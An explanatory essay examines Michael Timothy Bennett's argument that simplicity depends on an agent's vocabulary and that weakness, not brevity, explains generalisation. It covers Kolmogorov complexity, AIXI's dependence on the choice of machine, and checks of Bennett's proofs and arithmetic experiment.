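# Michael Timothy Bennett's "Is Complexity an Illusion?": simplicity, weakness and embodiment

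## What does it mean to call a hypothesis simple, and why does the language matter?

*Is Complexity an Illusion?*, a paper by Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University, is about why simple models tend to predict well. Bennett argues that how simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language in which an agent's body or hardware expresses it, so simplicity cannot be what makes the hypothesis succeed on new cases. He attributes that success to weakness, which means ruling out little, and argues that useful languages tend to give weak hypotheses short forms. Bennett posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of AGI-24, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (roughly, machines with the full range of human intellectual abilities).

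Ockham's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity, and the usual one is description length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) illustrate this measure with a coffee mug in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, which defends the theory that Bennett attacks. A mug with a word printed on it is more complex than the same mug without the word because it takes longer to describe. Similarly, "one thousand 9s in a row" completely describes a thousand-digit number, whereas a random thousand-digit number has no complete description much shorter than itself.

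How short a description is depends on the language it is written in. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of an equation that is simple in one coordinate system but may be complicated in another. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string of symbols, however messy, someone could construct a language in which its description is as short as they like.

### Complexity relative to a machine

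The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's way around this was to use computer programs as descriptions. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer, given a suitable encoding of it. Fix one such machine, U, and the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The machine U now plays the role of the language, so a string's complexity depends on the choice of U. The standard response is the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant. To print a string on machine B, we can attach its shortest program for machine A to an interpreter for A written in B's code. The interpreter has the same length for every string, so a string's complexity on B is at most its complexity on A plus that length. The same argument works with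 A and B swapped.

For this reason, Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat the measure as objective. They use it to make more precise a working rule that statisticians call minimum description length. The rule is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data when described with the hypothesis's help.

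The theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any complicated string, there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard this as a philosophical nuisance and compare such a machine to a computer with one long arbitrary number wired into its hardware. They want a "natural" machine without such biases, and propose that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

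Solomonoff induction turns this measure into a method of prediction. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each string a prior weight (its weight before any evidence) by summing over the minimal programs that make U print something beginning with that string. A program of length n contributes 2 to the power −n, so every extra bit halves its contribution. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of predicting what follows ten zeros. In the programming language Python, two lines will print zeros for ever, while ten zeros followed by endless ones need a counter and a condition. The all-zeros program is shorter, so the predictor should give another zero the higher probability. On a machine with different primitive operations, the second program is shorter and a one gets the higher probability, and nothing in Solomonoff's theory makes the first machine the right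 one.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that predicts its environment using Solomonoff's method and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but researchers have built approximations. Shane Legg and Hutter also proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward it collects across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure, provided that both use the same machine to define simplicity.

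### Where the choice of machine bites

Jan Leike and Hutter himself examine that proviso in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence that involves no chance, its total number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. They show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

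Their main construction is what they call the dogmatic prior. For any policy a computer could follow, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. One can then choose a universal machine that gives this environment a very large prior weight. An AIXI on that machine starts with a strong belief that leaving the policy will end all reward. Following the policy produces the same observations as a normal world would, so AIXI never gets evidence against this belief, and it keeps following the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero. If the policy predicts one bit in three correctly, so does AIXI, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

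The measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of machine. A dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with the ordinary machine, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum with some other machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but they are hard to exclude by a rule. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, where ε is the level of expected reward below which AIXI gives up the dogma. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about ten bits. The interpreter in the other direction grows with the complexity of the dogma, and a dogma such as "do nothing" is simple. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would therefore not obviously exclude a machine with that dogma, and Leike and Hutter point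 out that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

A predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine because it receives the data whatever it predicts, and its mistakes correct it. An agent that chooses its own actions can avoid the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter cite an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores more, which brings its average performance close to the optimum over time, whichever machine is used. However, this agent must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to expect will be disastrous.

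### How much data?

Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff's approach to prediction by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because predictions from different machines converge as the data grow. They add that a real reasoner's sequence is rarely short. If it includes everything the reasoner already knows (in the extreme, all of science) before the new observations, the choice of machine will hardly matter. Hutter had earlier conceded in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter.

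Neth objects to the reply because the convergence holds for the ideal, uncomputable method, but different computable approximations to it do not always converge. The proofs therefore don't guarantee eventual agreement for a method that someone could use.

Bennett has a different objection, which concerns what counts as success. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) accepts that in pure prediction a change of machine adds only a constant number of errors. But Bennett argues that any system with enough memory will eventually get everything right, if only by memorizing every case. Good learners therefore differ from bad ones in how much data they need, not in their eventual accuracy. In the 2024 paper Bennett calls this amount "the sole measure of performance" and takes intelligence to be sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs before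 it gets new cases right.

By that standard, a constant number of extra mistakes is exactly what we wanted to measure. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theory does not guarantee fewer than m mistakes, so a learner that lives for only m steps may get no benefit from it. This is a serious problem for a learner that meets something new with little relevant experience, but much less serious for one with a long and relevant history, where Rathmanner and Hutter's remedy mostly solves it. Someone who cares only about long-run accuracy can also reject Bennett's definition of intelligence, but that does not solve the problem for agents that act. As Bennett stresses again in *The Wrong Razor* (2026), the ranking of policies still depends on the machine, even if we accept the constant and grant that there is a natural machine.

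This leaves a puzzle, because simple models do tend to generalise in practice. One response is that preferring simplicity amounts to a hidden assumption about the subject matter. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the resulting worry that any justification of the preference is circular if it helps only where the domain is itself simple in the right sense. Bennett wants an explanation that does not start by assuming the world is simple, and this requires including the interpreter in the theory.

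### Bennett's formalism

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, explains the motivation using three functions. Let f₁ be a piece of software, f₂ the hardware that runs it and f₃ the environment, which includes whoever decides whether the software has succeeded. Success is then f₃(f₂(f₁)). Changing the hardware can change the result even if the software stays the same, so a claim about the success of f₁ is not well defined unless f₂ and f₃ are specified. Bennett calls the mistake of judging software alone computational dualism, after Descartes's division of mind from body.

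The 2024 definitions therefore begin with the environment rather than software. Bennett assumes a set of states, each a way the whole environment can be, and assumes nothing about what goes on inside a state. He uses "program" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of states. A program represents the fact that holds in exactly those states, so "the lamp is on" is the set of all states in which the lamp is on. Every other fact is also a program, including the condition of a transistor in a computer.

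No agent can use all of these facts. A vocabulary is the set of programs that an agent can use to describe or constrain the world. Bennett uses the term "abstraction layer" for whatever interprets the agent's statements, such as a laptop, a living body or a programming language. A vocabulary represents this layer in the mathematics. Bennett compares it to a window onto part of the environment. If the vocabulary contains every possible program, there is no abstraction. Embodiment matters because an agent's physical make-up fixes its vocabulary.

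A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together, which means that at least one state belongs to every one of them. Adding programs to a statement makes it more specific, and Bennett calls any statement that contains all the programs of x a completion of x. The extension of x is the set of its completions. With L for the set of all statements,

E(x) = { y ∈ L : x ⊆ y }

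The extension of a set of statements is everything that completes at least one of them. The length of a statement is the number of programs in it, and a shorter statement is simpler. Length depends on how the agent writes something down. The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, which measures how much the statement leaves open.

A task consists of a set of inputs, I, and a set of correct outputs, O. Inputs are statements, and outputs are completions of inputs. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, offers chess as an illustration: the input is a position on the board, an output is a sequence of moves from there, and the output is correct if it ends in victory for a particular player. A policy, π, is one more statement. Given an input, the agent must choose an output that completes both the input and the policy. The policy is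 correct when

E(I) ∩ E(π) = O

A policy is correct if the outputs that it and the inputs jointly allow are exactly the correct ones. It is incorrect if it allows even one wrong output or excludes a correct one. An agent with an incorrect policy may still produce a correct output by chance.

### A five-state example

Suppose the environment has five states, numbered 1 to 5, and an agent's vocabulary contains four programs:

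- i = {1, 2, 3}
- j = {1, 2, 4, 5}
- k = {1, 3, 4, 5}
- z = {1}

The input is i, so the agent knows the world is in state 1, 2 or 3. The correct output is state 1. The agent needs a policy that, together with i, leaves only state 1.

| Policy | Length | States the policy allows | States left once i holds | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {j} | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | No |
| {k} | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 | No |
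| {j, k} | 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 1 | Yes |
| {z} | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The table contains two correct policies, {z} and {j, k}. Neither j nor k is sufficient alone. {z} is the shorter policy, and {j, k} is the weaker.

The example treats outputs as states and measures weakness by the number of states a policy allows, whereas the definition counts statements. The difference matters because all four programs contain state 1, so any selection of them is a statement, and a literal count gives {z} eight completions and {j, k} four. Counting states is closer to what Bennett did in the 2023 experiments, which had 256 states, one for each string of eight bits, and whose outputs were complete strings.

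The lengths in the table apply only to this vocabulary. An agent that also had the program {1, 4, 5} could write the weaker policy with one program instead of two, and the policy would still allow the same three states. For the agent with only i, j, k and z, preferring short policies selects {z}, while preferring weak ones selects {j, k}. The two policies give the same answer on input i and differ only on states 4 and 5, about which i provides no evidence.

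## Does weakness predict generalisation better than simplicity?

The agent in the five-state example can't decide between {z} and {j, k} from what it has seen. In his 2023 paper, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett argues that the agent should choose the weaker policy, {j, k}. His 2024 argument about complexity uses this result as a premise, so it depends on the 2023 proof being correct.

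Bennett sums up the advice as "Bennett's razor": "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." This differs from Ockham's razor because a short statement can rule out a great deal. Bennett's example is "all things are blue crabs", which is simple but very far from weak. A long and complicated statement, meanwhile, may assert nothing. Bennett favours less specific explanations because we do not know which possibilities will come about, and a less specific statement contradicts fewer of them.

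If one hypothesis rules out everything that another does, and more, it cannot be more likely to be true than the other. But besides avoiding contradiction, a policy has to separate right outputs from wrong ones, which it cannot do if it rules out nothing.

### Three propositions

Bennett treats learning as a step from a smaller task to a larger one. The larger task has extra inputs, and its correct outputs include all those of the smaller task. The learner knows everything about the smaller task and knows that a larger one exists, but not what it is. It considers the policies that are correct for the smaller task and picks the one that scores highest on some measure, which Bennett calls a proxy. Weakness is one proxy. Another is 1 divided by a policy's length, which is highest for the shortest policy. The learner has generalised if the chosen policy is also correct for the larger task.

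Bennett's first two propositions are that choosing the weakest correct policy is sufficient and necessary to maximise the probability of generalising. The third is that choosing the shortest is neither. All three assume that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely. Bennett accepts that another proxy might do better on "cherry-picked" pairs of tasks, but argues that it would do worse overall.

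In the 2024 paper, Bennett defends the assumption by arguing that the environment is impartial between goals. Bennett goes further in the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), calling any other distribution "an unnecessary assumption".

The intuition behind the proof appears in an earlier preprint, *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), where Bennett describes weakness as an indication of how many tasks someone could use a model to complete. A model that works for more tasks seems more likely to work for the next one.

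### The counting argument

The proof of the first proposition turns this intuition into a count:

1. Take all the outputs that do not complete any known input. The known task gives no verdict on them. In the five-state example, these are states 4 and 5.
2. Any selection of these outputs might turn out to be correct in the larger task. If there are n of them, there are 2ⁿ selections. Here there are four: neither state, 4 alone, 5 alone, or both.
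3. Count the selections that lie entirely within what a policy allows. A policy that allows m of the n outputs contains 2ᵐ selections.
4. Divide the second number by the first to get the probability that the policy generalises, 2ᵐ/2ⁿ.
5. All the policies that are correct for the known task allow the same outputs on the known inputs. One can be weaker than another only by allowing more of the remaining outputs, so the probability rises with weakness.

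The policy {j, k} allows both states 4 and 5, so its probability of generalising is 4/4. The policy {z} allows neither, so its probability is 1/4. The 4/4 is suspect because it makes {j, k} certain to generalise even though the agent knows nothing about states 4 and 5.

For the second proposition, Bennett points out that a policy can be correct for the larger task only if it allows all of that task's correct outputs. It must therefore allow at least as many outputs as there are correct ones, and the weakest policy is the most likely to allow enough.

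### Does the count match the definition?

Both arguments concern whether a policy allows the correct outputs, but under Bennett's definition a correct policy must also exclude the wrong ones. The following check applies the printed definitions to the printed proof and is not a published refutation.

Suppose the agent's vocabulary also contains the program {2, 4}, and this becomes a second input. We already know that state 2 is wrong, but not whether state 4 is correct. (If the larger task counted state 2 as correct, both policies would fail.) Given the new input, {j, k} allows state 4, and {z} allows nothing.

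| Correct outputs of the larger task | {j, k} correct by the definition? | {z} correct by the definition? | {j, k} a success in the proof's count? | {z} a success in the proof's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two columns for {j, k} differ in the second row. If state 4 is wrong, {j, k} lets the agent choose a wrong output, so it is an incorrect policy. The proof still counts it as a success because it leaves out nothing correct. Under the definition, each policy is correct for one of the two larger tasks, so if the tasks are equally likely, each policy has a probability of one half of being correct.

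The same thing happens in general. A policy π is correct when E(I) ∩ E(π) = O, so for any given inputs I, exactly one set of correct outputs O fits the policy. Every policy that is correct for the known task is therefore correct for the same number of larger tasks, one for each way of adding inputs. If all tasks are equally likely, neither weakness nor shortness gives an advantage.

Bennett also applies the formula to a learner with no known task. The best policy is then the empty statement, which allows everything, and the formula gives it a probability of generalising of 1. By the definition, the empty statement is correct only for tasks in which no possible output is wrong.

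The argument for necessity has the same gap. A policy must be weak enough to include the correct outputs, but it can also be too weak, and the proof leaves out that kind of failure.

One claim in Bennett's abstract does hold, namely that no proxy does at least as well as weakness on all tasks and strictly better on at least one. It is true if every policy is correct for equally many larger tasks, since a gain on one task must then come with a loss on another. But under the same condition, the claim is also true of choosing the shortest policy, or the longest.

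### What would give weakness an advantage?

The simplest remedy is to require every input to have at least one correct output. Most tasks people care about already meet this requirement. With the input {2, 4}, state 4 would then have to be correct, so {j, k} would succeed and {z} would fail. A strong policy is more likely to leave some new input without any permitted output, which would then count as a failure.

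The requirement does not help weakness in every comparison. Suppose the new input is {4, 5}, and compare {j, k} with a stronger policy that allows only states 1 and 4. {j, k} is correct if 4 and 5 are both correct outputs, and the stronger policy is correct if only 4 is. The two policies are equally likely to be correct if all the non-empty answers are equally likely. If each input has exactly one correct output, {j, k} must fail, while the stronger policy has an even chance.

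Another remedy is to assume that unseen outputs are usually correct. Let each have an independent probability q of being correct. If the new inputs bring n unseen outputs into play, a policy that allows m of them is correct with probability

qᵐ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

If all tasks are assumed to be equally likely, q is one half and m makes no difference. The weakest policy is best when q is above one half, and the most restrictive policy is best when q is below it. A low q may be more realistic for a task such as chess, where most sequences of moves do not end in victory for a given player.

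One could also redefine success so that a policy succeeds whenever it excludes no correct output. This definition would make the count right, and it is close to the intuition in the 2022 preprint. But an agent following a "successful" policy may still choose a wrong output.

The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory would lead us to expect the tie between policies. If every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, the seen cases carry no information about them, and all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen cases. Under a related version, in a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, every learner does badly on some task that another learner would do well on.

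*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses that version, and one justification it considers for preferring simplicity is the assumption that the world itself is simple. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), a study of why deep neural networks generalise, similarly concludes that claims about simplicity help only as far as they encode empirical features of the domain. A preference for weakness needs the same kind of support, which is awkward for Bennett because he wanted to avoid such assumptions.

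### The 2025 revision

Bennett has since revised the proof. In the thesis, Bennett credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out that the original miscounted the tasks, and calls the mistake "a significant error which has now been corrected". The new version treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, whatever their inputs. It also assumes that at least one policy is correct for both the known task and the larger one.

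In the five-state example, this sorts the larger tasks into four groups, whose correct outputs are state 1 alone, states 1 and 4, states 1 and 5, or states 1, 4 and 5. Given suitable inputs, {j, k} is correct for at least one task in every group, while {z} is correct only for tasks in the first. The figures are therefore 4/4 and 1/4, as before.

However, a policy can be correct for one task in a group and incorrect for another. State 1 is the only correct output both for the original task, whose only input is i, and for the larger task in which the input {2, 4} has no correct output. The revised proof treats these tasks as equivalent, but the policy {j, k} is correct for the first and incorrect for the second. Bennett groups them because he regards them as the same goal pursued in different circumstances, but whether the policy permits a mistake depends on those circumstances.

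The other new assumption does not break the tie either. One of the two policies is correct in each row of the table above, so both larger tasks meet the condition.

The revision also shows that the advantage of weakness depends on what is treated as equally likely. Weakness has no advantage when probability is spread evenly over tasks, but a large one when it is spread evenly over sets of correct outputs and a policy gets credit for a whole group if it is correct for one member. In *The Wrong Razor*, Bennett rests the case for weakness on a different assumption, which the abstract calls "exchangeable unseen requirements".

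### Can the shortest policy differ from the weakest?

For the third proposition, Bennett needs a case in which length and weakness favour different policies. The printed example has eleven programs and six full descriptions of the world, which we can treat as six states. The two inputs leave three of these states possible, and two of the three are correct. Bennett lists two correct policies, {z} and {j, k}, whose programs are different from those in the five-state example. {z} is shorter and allows two states, while {j, k} is weaker and allows four.

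The list omits {j}. Five of the six states contain j. The inputs leave three states open, and of those, only the two correct ones contain j, so {j} is a correct policy. It is as short as {z} and weaker than {j, k}. The weakest policy in the example is therefore also one of the shortest. A learner that minimises length might still pick {z} in the tie, but it could pick {j} without using a longer policy. The example appears unchanged in the thesis.

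Using the five-state example instead easily fixes this mistake, because {j} alone is not correct there. Length and weakness can favour different policies, as Bennett says. The further claim that the learner should then choose by weakness depends on the first two propositions.

### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett also compared the two proxies on a computer. In the thesis, Bennett recalls expecting them to amount to the same thing and being "astounded" when they did not.

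The tasks were binary addition and multiplication, with four bits of input followed by four bits of output. Each operation has sixteen correct eight-bit strings, one for each possible input. In each trial, Bennett's program deleted the same bit position from all sixteen strings, and the learner had to restore the missing bit. The learner received between 4 and 14 of the complete strings as examples, and found the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them. Both policies were written with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

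The program then applied each policy to all sixteen incomplete strings. A policy counted as generalising only if it allowed exactly the sixteen correct strings. This is the strict standard in the definition, so the experiment tests something that the proof does not establish. Every input had a correct output, which is the condition that can help weakness.

Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer trials at the larger numbers because those trials took longer. The table gives the share of trials in which each policy generalised, with 95% margins of error.

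| Operation | Examples seen, out of 16 | Weakest policy | Shortest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 |

With 14 examples, the weakest policy generalised more than twice as often as the shortest, a gap much larger than the margins of error. With 6 examples of addition, the two policies did almost equally well. The largest ratio, fivefold, comes from 6 examples of multiplication, where both policies nearly always failed. In 256 trials, rates of 0.05 and 0.01 would mean about thirteen successes against three, so the ratio is very uncertain.

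The abstract of the 2024 paper overstates the result as a "110 - 500% improvement". In 2023, Bennett reported that the weakest policy generalised at 110% to 500% of the simplest policy's rate, which is an improvement of 10% to 400%. The abstract of the thesis words this correctly.

Bennett also measured how many of the sixteen correct strings each policy allowed, even when it did not generalise fully. With 6 examples of addition, the weakest policy allowed 75% of the correct strings on average and the shortest allowed 48%. This measure does not penalise policies for also allowing wrong strings, so it favours weak policies by construction, and a policy that allowed every string would score 100%.

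The experiment is good evidence that preferring weakness beat preferring brevity on these two operations in this language, but it cannot show much more. The trials varied the examples and the missing bit but always used the same two operations, so the margins of error don't cover variation between tasks. Addition and multiplication are also highly regular, and they aren't a random sample of all possible tasks. Bennett himself argues that length depends on the vocabulary, so the shortest policies might have done better in a language with different basic operations.

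Bennett suggests that weakness also explains the success of the Apperception Engine, a Google DeepMind program that finds rules behind sequences of observations. The engine searches only for rules that apply to everything of a given kind, written in a language tailored to the sequences, and Bennett argues that this makes its rules weak. This is plausible, but Bennett did not measure the weakness of the engine's rules or compare them with shorter ones.

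Bennett's later accounts rely on the same experiment. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), a two-page summary of his thesis, repeats the "110 - 500% improvement" and reports no larger test. In it, Bennett also predicts that the approach will produce more reliable systems if scaled up.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) examines the tendency of common neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. The researchers built a tool that adjusts this tendency to suit each dataset, and tried it in four areas where they suspected that simplicity was a handicap, including tabular data and algorithmic problems. They found that the usual bias is not the best one for some tasks, though they still regard simplicity as a good assumption on average. This supports Bennett's doubts about simplicity, but the study did not test weakness as an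 alternative.

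## Why does Bennett call complexity an illusion, and why do simple models still generalise?

In the 2024 paper, Bennett treats the case for weakness as settled and tries to explain why preferring short hypotheses often helps in practice. It should not help if weakness makes hypotheses generalise and length is only a matter of language. His Proposition 1 is that all policies would be equally simple for an agent that could use every possible program, so simplicity could not predict anything. Proposition 2 is that an agent with a limited vocabulary may have short policies that are also weak, and their shortness will then seem to explain their success.

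### An agent with every program

In Bennett's formalism, any set of states is a program. This includes the set of states in which all of a policy's programs hold together, however long the policy is. An agent whose vocabulary contains every program can therefore replace the whole policy with that single program.

In the five-state example, the full vocabulary has 32 programs, one for each subset of states. One of them, f = {1, 4, 5}, holds in exactly the states that {j, k} allows, so the agent can write {f} instead. The weak policy is then as short as the strong policy {z}. Only the empty statement, which rules out nothing, is shorter.

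Bennett concludes that "There is no objective notion of complexity" and that complexity is an illusion created by abstraction. This goes further than Leike and Hutter's finding that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of machine, because Bennett claims that simplicity is unrelated to intelligence when there is no interpreter between the agent and the world.

### Does the proof work?

The printed proof does not work. Bennett infers that {j, k} and {f} have the same extension because they hold in the same states, but he defines a statement's extension as the set of its completions, meaning the statements that contain it. {i, j, k} is a completion of {j, k} but not of {f}. Under this definition, two different statements never have the same extension. Every statement is a completion of itself, so two statements with the same extension would contain each other and therefore be identical.

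With all 32 programs available, {f} also has 97,928 completions, exactly twice as many as the 48,964 of {j, k}. In general, if two statements hold in the same states, each extra program in one of them halves its number of completions. Shortening the policy therefore doubles its weakness, which by the 2023 theorem should help it to generalise. Proposition 1 was supposed to show that an agent can always shorten a policy without making it weaker.

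Bennett's later definitions have the same problem. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) applies the formalism to consciousness and repeats the definitions of extension and equivalence in its appendix, adding only that the vocabulary is finite. Bennett's thesis also keeps both definitions, but it informally describes an extension as being like the part of a truth table in which the statement is true. This suggests that Bennett has truth in mind and that the formal definition fails to capture it.

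The obvious repair is to treat statements as equivalent when they hold in the same states, and to measure weakness by counting those states. The policies {j, k} and {f} then both have a weakness of 3, {z} has a weakness of 1, and the replacement works. The same equivalence must apply to inputs and outputs, because otherwise {f} would exclude outputs such as {i, j, k} and would not be a correct policy for the original task.

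The 2023 theorem would then need restating in terms of states, because its proof counts statements. The restated version would still reward a policy for allowing the right outputs without penalising it for allowing wrong ones. The main point of Proposition 1 doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Two policies that hold in the same states permit the same things, so rewriting one as the other can't change how well it performs.

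The repair also works only if the environment is finite. If there are infinitely many states and the vocabulary contains every program, all policies made of finitely many programs have equally many completions. Counting the states each policy allows doesn't help either when policies allow infinitely many. Weakness would then fail to rank many policies, just as length does. The 2023 theorem assumed a finite vocabulary, but the 2024 paper introduces that assumption only after Proposition 1.

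### Is "illusion" the right word?

Few agents, if any, could use the full vocabulary. The environment in the 2023 experiments had only 256 states, yet a full vocabulary for it would contain 2²⁵⁶ programs, or about 10⁷⁷. Bennett can reply that Proposition 1 describes a limiting case and is not a design for an agent. It shows what happens to simplicity when the vocabulary contains every program.

A defender of complexity could also object that Bennett measures length by counting programs, which leaves out the information needed to pick one. Picking one program from 2²⁵⁶ takes 256 yes-or-no answers, so the complexity may have moved from the policy into the choice of program. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if every program takes 256 answers, all policies are still equally complex. To make some programs take fewer answers than others, we would have to choose a code, and that would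 bring back the dependence on language.

Still, "illusion" is a strong word for this, because a policy does have a definite length in a given vocabulary. The mistake is to treat that length as a property of the policy alone, when it also depends on the vocabulary.

### Three vocabularies for the same policies

Proposition 2 concerns agents that lack some programs. If an agent has no one program for a policy, it has to combine several, so policies differ in length. The programs the agent has determine which policies are short.

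The table compares two policies in three vocabularies. The strong policy allows only state 1, and the weak one allows states 1, 4 and 5. Both are correct for the original task. The third vocabulary replaces j, k and z with f = {1, 4, 5}, m = {1, 2} and n = {1, 3}.

| Vocabulary | Shortest form of the strong policy | Shortest form of the weak policy | Which is shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, j, k, z | {z}, one program | {j, k}, two programs | The strong policy |
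| All 32 programs | {z}, one program | {f}, one program | Neither |
| i, f, m, n | Two programs, such as {m, n} | {f}, one program | The weak policy |

Each policy allows the same things in every row. An agent that prefers short policies chooses the strong policy with the first vocabulary and the weak one with the third. If weak policies generalise better, the agent with the third vocabulary will do well by following Ockham's razor, but only because of how its vocabulary happens to divide up the world.

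Bennett describes this as confounding, and illustrates the term with a bad injury. People who ride in an ambulance are more likely to die than people who don't, because a bad injury leads to both the ambulance and the death. Among people with equally bad injuries, those who get an ambulance may be less likely to die. In Bennett's explanation, weakness corresponds to the injury, shortness to the ambulance and generalisation to the death. If this is right, shortness should not predict generalisation among equally weak policies.

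In the abstract, Bennett puts the conclusion more strongly, writing that complexity "has no causal influence on generalisation". That is true of a single policy, since rewriting it doesn't change what it allows, but not of a learner that chooses policies by length. In the first and third rows of the table, such a learner chooses different policies because the lengths have changed.

### Why would useful vocabularies favour weak policies?

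The table shows that a vocabulary can make weak policies short. To explain why simplicity works in practice, Bennett also has to show that real vocabularies tend to do this. His argument is informal and starts from physical limits.

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the entropy of a bounded system with a given energy. Bennett takes this to mean that any body or computer contains a finite amount of information, and so has a finite vocabulary. But Proposition 2 needs a vocabulary with programs missing, and a finite vocabulary can still be complete. The full vocabulary for five states is finite, for example, and there the two policies are equally short. Bennett could reply that a body is only a small part of its environment, so it can't have a program for every set of the environment's states.

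Something must then determine which programs an agent has, and for computers, engineers do this. Bennett compares x86, the basic instruction set of many processors, with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. x86 has a more general purpose and so, according to Bennett, expresses weaker constraints. He argues that engineers generally make each layer as versatile as its purpose allows.

For living things, natural selection takes the engineer's place. It favours organisms that adapt to new circumstances. Bennett equates these with organisms whose policies generalise, and therefore with those that have weak policies. The vocabulary belongs to the whole body, not just the brain. Bennett and colleagues hold that no two organisms share a vocabulary, because they would then have the same body. On this view, people agree about what is simple because similar pressures shaped their bodies and languages.

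There is also pressure to keep vocabularies small, because each added program can double the number of statements an agent must search when it learns or acts. Bennett argues that a body under pressure both to have few programs and to express weak policies must give those policies short forms.

A small example shows why this last step is plausible. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe the world, giving eight states. One agent has six programs, a "yes" and a "no" for each fact. It can write 26 policies besides the empty one. A policy with one program allows four states, one with two programs allows two, and one with three programs allows one, so shorter policies are always weaker. Another agent has eight programs, one for each state. No two of its programs can be true together, so it can write only eight policies, each the strongest possible because it allows a single state. The first agent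 has fewer programs but can write more policies, including weaker ones.

The example works because combining programs can only narrow what a policy allows. An agent can build strong policies out of weak programs but not the reverse, so an economical vocabulary will tend to start with weak programs.

### How much does this explain?

The same fact creates a difficulty for Bennett. If adding a program never lets a policy allow more, then shortness and weakness are correlated to some degree in every vocabulary. Whenever one statement contains another, the longer one has fewer completions and allows no more states. We don't need natural selection to explain this part of the correlation.

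The paper's illustration of Proposition 2 shows only this. Bennett uses a vocabulary of two programs, a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}, and notes that {a} and {b} are each both shorter and weaker than {a, b}. But {a, b} is just {a} with another condition added. By a literal count of completions, even the original five-state vocabulary passes Bennett's test, because each program added to a statement halves the count. Yet the short policy {z} there allows fewer states than the longer {j, k}. The third vocabulary in the table is a better illustration, since neither {f} nor {m, n} contains the other.

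Bennett can fairly answer that the interesting comparisons are between policies that do not contain one another, and that the choice of vocabulary decides those, but this leaves less of the correlation for natural selection to explain. The formalism also matters, because its statements join programs only with "and", whereas most languages also have "or". "The mug is red or blue" is longer than "the mug is red" and rules out less, so in a language with "or", length and weakness can easily favour different hypotheses.

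Proposition 2 shows that weakness can confound the relationship between simplicity and generalisation, but not that it explains the correlation scientists and engineers have noticed. Showing that would require measuring the weakness of successful hypotheses in a real language and comparing it with their length. The 2024 paper has no experiment of its own.

The argument from natural selection has the same problem as the 2023 theorem. If all tasks are equally likely, weak policies have no advantage under Bennett's definition of correctness, so selection for organisms that generalise would not favour weak policies. Bennett would need to argue that organisms face tasks in which weak, permissive policies tend to be right. That is plausible where many different behaviours keep an animal alive, but less so where most behaviours kill it.

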